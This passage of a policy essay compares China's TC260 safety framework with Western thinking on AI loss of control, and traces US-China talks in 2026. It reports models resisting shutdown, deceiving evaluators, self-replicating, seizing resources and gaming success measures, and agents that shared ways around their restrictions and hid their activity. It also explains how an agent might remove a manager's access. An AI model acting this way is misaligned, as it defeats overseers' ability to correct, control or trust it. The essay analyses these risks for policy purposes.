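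As for exaggeration, Newport recalled that in 2023 a former OpenAI engineer had been certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Others thought Anthropic's warnings did not go far enough. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the June essay understated both the obstacles to a slowdown and the danger of a model copying itself out of its developer's control. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) cited Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

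### Beijing's response on 14 September

On 14 September, the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

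The newspaper's claim about containment had some basis. Amodei wanted the United States to slow China's progress, including by keeping its restrictions on sales of the most advanced chips. He also wrote in the same essay that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

The shared date was probably a coincidence. TC260 had released the two earlier versions at about the same time of year, and it could hardly have drafted 48 pages over a weekend. The two bodies also had different audiences, since the Foreign Ministry was answering a proposal about relations between states and TC260 was advising companies in China.

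Officials could also agree with much of Amodei's diagnosis and still reject his remedy. The principles of Framework 3.0 allow for stronger safeguards without a slower pace, and a slowdown would give the country that is behind a longer wait to reach the leader's current position. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and everyone starts working at half speed, they would need 16 months to reach the point where the American companies are today, and chip restrictions would make the wait longer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place, and suggested that Washington threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual deal.

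Beijing had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, the company called for tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to computing power, so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead". In June, Amodei published a policy essay proposing a coalition of the United States and its allies, which another commentary from Fudan University interpreted partly in light of Anthropic's own position. The same month, the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. An official in Beijing could therefore see a plea for restraint from Anthropic as an attempt to keep China behind.

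The word "fearmongering" is harder to reconcile with China's own statements. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong of the CAC had said that the risk of an extreme loss of control was emerging, citing some of the same kinds of incident as Amodei. Guo did not dispute any particular danger, so his remarks contradicted Wang's mostly in tone. Beijing also had an interest in rejecting the proposal, because doing so spared Chinese companies from pressure to slow down.

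Others in China were more open to talks. On 15 September, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Lim thinks Beijing is willing to deal with the risks but wants an equal role when countries set the standards.

### The summit and the incident channel

Talks began within a week. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges between the two governments' teams as candid and constructive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

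Amodei took a broader proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and, after that, a global alert system. Pakistan, a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that when his team tried to use closed American models against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked it. The team had defended itself with an open Chinese model instead.

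Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump met at the White House the next day. Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop "always under human control". Roytburg thought this echoed the previous day's speeches at the UN, although Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July.

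The summit produced more than Trump's post suggested it would. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and on calling AI "super intelligence". The Trump administration prefers that name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not limit it to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense of machines far more intelligent than people.

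According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had yet said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, officials might disagree over whether a break-in that caused little damage was serious enough to report. A channel between governments would also do nothing about slow reporting by companies, such as OpenAI's late notice to Australia.

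McFaul (2026) writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that Trump was on his way to China on 18 November. None of these accounts shows whether the dialogue met by the end of the month as planned. A meeting between the two presidents would not by itself have fulfilled that commitment.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline, and he proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also revealed Anthropic had delayed training. But he still wanted both talks with China and export controls, the combination that had angered Beijing in September. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in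 his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks a deal with Beijing will probably be necessary. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

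## Where the Chinese and Western accounts match and where they differ

The table compares TC260's treatment of the four behaviours and three related dangers with the nearest Western counterpart. The last column shows only how well the descriptions agree, since the two sides can describe a danger similarly and still propose different safeguards.

| Behaviour | Chinese treatment | Closest Western counterpart | Match |
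|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | A model may take permissions and outside resources, without authorisation, to finish a task (2026) | Resources as an instrumental goal in Omohundro and Bostrom | Close |
| Self-replication | One step in the scenarios of 2024 and 2025; absent from the 2026 list of model faults | A possible source of loss of control in the EU code of practice | Partial |
| Power-seeking | "External power" in 2024 and 2025; only system permissions in the 2026 list of model faults | Instrumental convergence; Carlsmith's six-claim argument | Partial |
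| Recursive self-improvement | A trend that AI "already" shows, and that people may fail to control (2026) | Good's intelligence explosion; Anthropic's June essay | Close |
| Deception of evaluators | A model may deceive evaluators and hide its abilities (2026) | Reportable deception under California's SB 53 | Close |
| Resistance to shutdown | Industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script (2026) | Self-preservation in Omohundro and Bostrom; Google DeepMind's framework | Close |
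| Gradual loss of control | Effects on jobs and social structure; users keep the final say over agents | Passive loss of control; *Gradual Disempowerment* | Weak |

The Chinese and Western accounts of resource acquisition match closely. TC260 now gives the same motive for it as Omohundro and Bostrom do, but only for resources that a model needs for its current task.

China's TC260 and OpenAI raised much the same worry about AI self-improvement in September 2026. OpenAI warned on 22 September, eight days after TC260, that people could end up unable to supervise research they no longer understand, as Zhang Jing (2026) reports in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, an interview with the AI safety researcher Ma Xingjun of Fudan University. But Chinese and Western accounts classify the risk differently. In April, Google DeepMind merged its risk category for misaligned models with the one for automated AI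 research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's policy. TC260's framework mentions self-improvement in its preface and misbehaving models in its list of faults, but doesn't connect them.

Ma's experiments suggest that the two belong together. In research on self-improvement, Ma found that an AI system sometimes reported a task as finished after changing the measure of success. In a loop where each generation helps to build the next, that measure determines which changes are kept, so a system that tampers with it could pass the fault on to later generations. Changing the measure is also an example of deceiving evaluators, which TC260 and California's lawmakers describe in similar terms.

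The Chinese and Western accounts also match closely on resistance to shutdown. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had extended its safety reviews to models that may resist shutdown, and a year later TC260 described cases of such resistance.

Self-replication is rated only "partial" because TC260 does not count it among present faults. Western companies have also given it less prominence, so neither side's documents reflect how much stronger the experimental evidence has become.

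The Chinese and Western accounts match least on gradual loss of control. Framework 2.0 contained the starting point of the Western argument, a warning quoted by Sheehan and Singer that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this change leads to a loss of political influence, whereas TC260 treated it as a labour market problem. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies loss of control, also describes how a society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" over the long term.

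Chinese policy promotes the kind of rapid adoption that worries these Western writers. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Western governments encourage adoption too, but a national target makes it harder for an official to ask whether an office has handed over too much to AI.

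### Reasons for seeking power

In its list of model faults, TC260 explains why a model would take resources but not why it would seek power over people. Western authors spell out the missing steps. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep the company's electricity bill below a limit for a year. A manager can change the agent's instructions at any time, and a change might stop the agent from meeting the limit. An agent that cared only about the bill and planned far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to remove the manager's access.

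Chinese researchers cover some of what TC260 leaves out. Ma argues that agents have no built-in values and depend on the rewards their designers choose. Ma also argues that agents' goals become more varied as they improve themselves. This is close to the Western claim that training can produce the wrong goals.

An even closer parallel appeared in the Party's journal *Qiushi*, which warned on 16 November 2026 that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reported the warning. Some Chinese readers take the journal's term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, so it may not refer to Good's theory. But the warning does include the premise that TC260's earlier scenarios lacked, a mismatch between an AI's goals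 and human expectations.

The omission matters more to testers than to engineers. An engineer can build a reliable off switch without knowing why a model might resist it, and Thorstad and Tarsney still dispute the theory. But a tester needs a theory to decide which tasks to give a model. If models seek power as a means to other goals, the tester should use long tasks in which control over an overseer would help, because short tasks would rarely reveal power-seeking.

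### Capability thresholds

TC260's grading principle specifies no dangerous abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still starts from such abilities. METR's template for policies like DeepMind's, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU code.

Grading by use can miss a dangerous model that is still in the laboratory, while capability thresholds can miss a mediocre model that may deserve strict safeguards because it runs a dam. For loss of control, missing the laboratory model is more worrying.

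Both China and the West have exceptions to this divide. Lee describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which "yellow lines" work much like early warnings and "red lines" much like limits. The laboratory also promotes an "AI-45° Law", the idea that capability and safety should rise together, like a line drawn at 45 degrees. In the West, SB 53 selects the models it covers by the computing power used in training, which is a poor indicator of whether a model can copy itself.

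Western thresholds are also weaker than they sound. According to the review of Google DeepMind's policy, the company still relies too much on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A company that sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result can be lenient with itself at each step.

Few Chinese companies have made comparable promises in an international forum. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which AI developers promised to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. Lee adds that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for such risks without publishing the results. If the reports are right, DeepSeek may have internal limits that outsiders cannot compare with Google's.

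### Self-awareness

The clearest theoretical difference between the two accounts was self-awareness, which TC260 included in its 2024 and 2025 scenarios but Omohundro and Bostrom left out.

Chinese experts have since told the public that AI can get out of control without being conscious. On 27 September 2026 the Yangcheng Evening News republished a report by state television's website, *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* ("AI getting out of control does not mean it has become conscious"). The expert in the report describes an attack by an AI system as goal-driven execution. Researchers gave the model a task, and the model planned and carried out its own way of completing it.

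This explanation is almost the same as the Western one. It implies that an ordinary product with no inner life could break into a hospital's network because the files there would help with its task. But a viewer who feared only conscious machines might wrongly conclude that there was nothing left to fear. State media had an obvious interest in calming the public two weeks after the arguments about extinction in Silicon Valley, although that does not make the expert wrong.

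Ma takes a similar but less reassuring view. He says that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated. But he also worries that capable agents could develop without effective limits, and that people might then be unable to understand what the agents do. Calling AI a tool is more useful for deciding who is responsible for it than for determining whether anyone can stop it.

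The term "self-aware" causes some of the confusion because it can mean that a system is conscious or that it represents facts about itself, such as who oversees it and whether it is in a test. Framework 3.0's list of model faults and Google DeepMind's 2025 levels for instrumental reasoning both deal with self-awareness in the second sense, which testers can measure without a theory of consciousness.

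### What else counts as AI safety

Framework 3.0 covers loss of control alongside subjects that Western safety policies usually leave to other laws. TC260 warns in several places that attacks or bad training data could make a model produce "illegal information", which in China includes some political speech. The same fault in a model can let someone trick it into criticising the leadership or writing instructions for fraud.

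Work on censorship does not transfer easily to agents. Ma says earlier content-safety methods relied mostly on data and struggle with agents. An agent may do harm through a series of commands that each look innocent, which a filter that judges single sentences could miss. According to Ma, Chinese governance is now moving its focus from model outputs to the behaviour of agents. If so, using the word "safety" for both may obscure a real change in the work.

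TC260 also lists among AI risks the possibility that other countries will cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Amodei, by contrast, treats American chip restrictions as part of a plan to reduce AI risk. The two governments could therefore agree to discuss "AI safety" and arrive at the negotiations with opposite demands. China also has its own AI export controls, and Concordia AI devoted an October 2026 issue of its newsletter to new ones.

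The Chinese and Western accounts are easier to reconcile on closed models. TC260 complains that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of these models, and Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators addresses much the same problem. The complaint also benefits Chinese companies, several of which compete by publishing their models' weights.

This broader sense of safety includes development. Part one of Framework 3.0 opens by making innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), in the same paragraph that calls for guidelines on catastrophic risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Cao that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity in the age of AI, but added that development cannot last if people ignore safety. An American company could say much the same to its investors, but TC260 includes it in the document on safety.

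### Models that nobody can recall

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published. TC260 has recognised the risks of open models for some time. In Framework 2.0 it warned that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", according to Sheehan and Singer. They found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Such assessment can prevent a mistake only if it is done before release.

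Loss of control is also harder to contain in a published model than in a closed one. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026. A developer that found such a tendency in a closed model could withdraw the model while looking for a fix, but it could not withdraw copies of a published model that were already in use. An agreement between Beijing and Washington to suspend a dangerous model would not stop the use of those copies either.

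The defence of Hugging Face in July showed a benefit of open models. Hugging Face's team fell back on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on its own hardware, so no company abroad could refuse the team's requests or cut off its access.

"Control" therefore has two meanings here. Publishing the weights gives each user more control over their own copy but leaves nobody in control of all the copies together. A government that fears dependence on American companies will highly value users' control over their own copies, while a researcher who fears self-replicating AI will worry about the lack of overall control. TC260 has reason to care about both, which may be why it lists the faults of open and closed models side by side without choosing between them.

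Companies have options between withholding a model and releasing it all at once. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find faults while it can still stop the release, but the last stage is as irreversible as any other release. Export controls could in principle have restricted publication, but Concordia AI wrote in its headline on the October rules that they were "not the end of open weight".

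### Whose control?

The term "human control" does not specify which humans have control. On 13 September 2026, the day before the framework came out, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave one answer in an essay on AI risks for a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Caixin's notice of the essay links it to the modernisation of the national security system under China's new five-year plan.

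Chen lists six risks, beginning with political security. According to an extract on the financial site JRJ, more than 500 million people in China now use AI products, and hostile forces can use forged videos and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply, threatening the political system and its ideology. The other five risks are cyberattacks, theft and leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare.

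None of the six is loss of control. Chen names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but as tools that let states and organisations attack China's infrastructure faster. Western researchers worried about models like these partly because they had acted without orders, whereas in Chen's account an enemy directs them. Even the passage on OpenClaw concerns outsiders who take over a user's device.

Lee, who works for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, calls the essay the clearest evidence that China's debate is different from America's. Americans argue about safety and speed, and focus on the model. Lee thinks the main tension in China is between control and speed, because officials want rapid adoption without weakening the Communist Party's control over information, data and social order. Chen's remedies fit this reading. Lee says they include stronger Party leadership, tighter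 management of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology.

The same priorities affect companies. Lee argues that a Chinese developer usually has more to fear from breaking the rules on political content than from crossing a future capability threshold. Even so, Lee accepts that China has a smaller community working on extreme risks, and that this community has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

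Confidence in the state may also make the Western fear seem remote in China. The journalist Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing's response to a rogue AI could be to "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up those responsible. China could probably do this faster than most democracies. But a blackout in China would not stop a copy on a server abroad, and a system that had spread through thousands of devices could resume when the network came back.

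Lee overstates what Chen's essay shows about the government as a whole. A security minister can be expected to write about spies and subversion, and TC260 works under a different authority. Chen's ministry has also publicised misbehaving agents. On 17 September the China News Service reported details from the ministry about AI agents that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum". This is almost certainly the case described by Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, in which agents apparently linked to OpenAI edited a German wiki on a large scale. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions, and discussed how to hide what they were doing. The ministry's decision to explain this to the public suggests that its interest goes beyond political rumours, although the story also embarrassed an American company.

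Concordia AI and Chinese safety researchers treat loss of control as a concern in its own right, and their work does not depend on protecting the Party's image. Concordia AI led its 10 September newsletter with the CAC's warning about loss of control. Ma's group is trying to make self-improvement safe, and says that stray incidents help it design better systems. Zheng treats escapes from tests as established, their spread into ordinary use as a risk still to be assessed, and a pause as a separate policy choice.

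Concordia AI specialises in these risks and looks for signs that officials share its concern, but it also reports evidence that they do not. An earlier issue of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, covered a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that humans could lose control of human-level AI, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank made that judgement before the break-ins of summer 2026.

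The two readings are partly compatible, because a party that wants to control everything important has a strong reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. A political motive can therefore support a sincere concern. The readings differ on remedies. Filtering rumours does nothing to stop a model from copying itself, while logs, permissions and outside tests would help against both a disobedient agent and a hostile one.

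The two accounts also differ when an AI system obeys perfectly. Suppose an agent censors a city's social media exactly as officials instruct. The officials are still in control, but residents may have lost a way to influence them. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 World AI Conference that AI should always be controlled by humanity, according to AI Safety in China. Neither that phrase nor Xi's later one distinguishes between officials and residents.

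Western texts have a similar gap. SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which could mean a handful of executives. Elections, courts and a free press give outsiders some means of challenging those executives, so the political systems do differ, even though the definitions share the gap.

### Belief, vocabulary or diplomacy

Chinese officials may use the same words as Western researchers because they have reached the same conclusions. Or they may have adopted the words without the reasoning, or be using them to influence foreign governments. Different explanations can be true of different people, and each leads to different expectations.

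The idea that TC260 borrowed its vocabulary from Western accounts best fits the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, in which the committee listed several alarming behaviours, gave no reasons for them and proposed almost nothing that would stop them. The idea fits Framework 3.0 less well, because the committee now describes cases and states the engineering problems they raise.

Some evidence also points to diplomatic signalling. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart says that Beijing used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, an expert in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* expected at most "some rhetorical signal" from the meeting. Xi and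 Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little had followed from that agreement.

*Qiushi*'s warning in November is harder to explain as diplomacy, since the journal is written for Party members. But foreign analysts also read it closely, and the warning appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. However, some readers take it as the journal's own opinion, and it contains no call to slow down.

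Shared belief is best documented among researchers. Three senior figures at Tsinghua University helped write the 2024 *Science* paper on irreversible loss of control, and Ma studies self-improvement directly. The evidence is less clear for companies. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that human-level AI was coming. Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That would explain why Zhipu can say, without much apparent alarm, that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", since people who expect AI to stop near the human level have less reason to fear that it will outwit them.

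Words alone cannot settle the question, so the analyst Kyle Chan's comparison with climate policy is useful. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese leaders really believe in climate change because they accept costs that energy security would not justify. China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance, and cutting emissions from steel and cement. The equivalent for AI would be a sacrifice that neither censorship nor competition with America required:

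- *A binding rule on loss of control, with penalties.* Officials who had only borrowed the vocabulary would have little reason to write one, because it would burden Chinese companies.
- *A delayed or cancelled release.* If regulators held back a competitive Chinese model because it resisted shutdown, that would be strong evidence of belief.
- *Open reporting of Chinese incidents.* Officials have so far dwelt on American failures, which cost them nothing to publicise.
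- *Engineers at the talks.* Hart regards the presence of technical experts as the sign that Beijing is serious.

By this standard the evidence is mixed. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability, and Concordia AI reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a new safety department. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) finds that China's AI industry can no longer treat safety as a minor concern so easily. But these steps came from companies, and Moonshot's addressed misuse rather than loss of control. The government's most expensive commitments are still to AI adoption.

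American companies do not clearly pass the test either. Zheng finds it very odd that the firms issuing the warnings keep developing and releasing stronger models. He suspects that talk of safety may also help them compete, though he does not think their continued releases prove that they are inventing the danger. A sceptic in Washington could raise the same suspicion about the Chinese government's talk of safety.

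Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent added that both wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little detail, so it does not show which of the three explanations is right.
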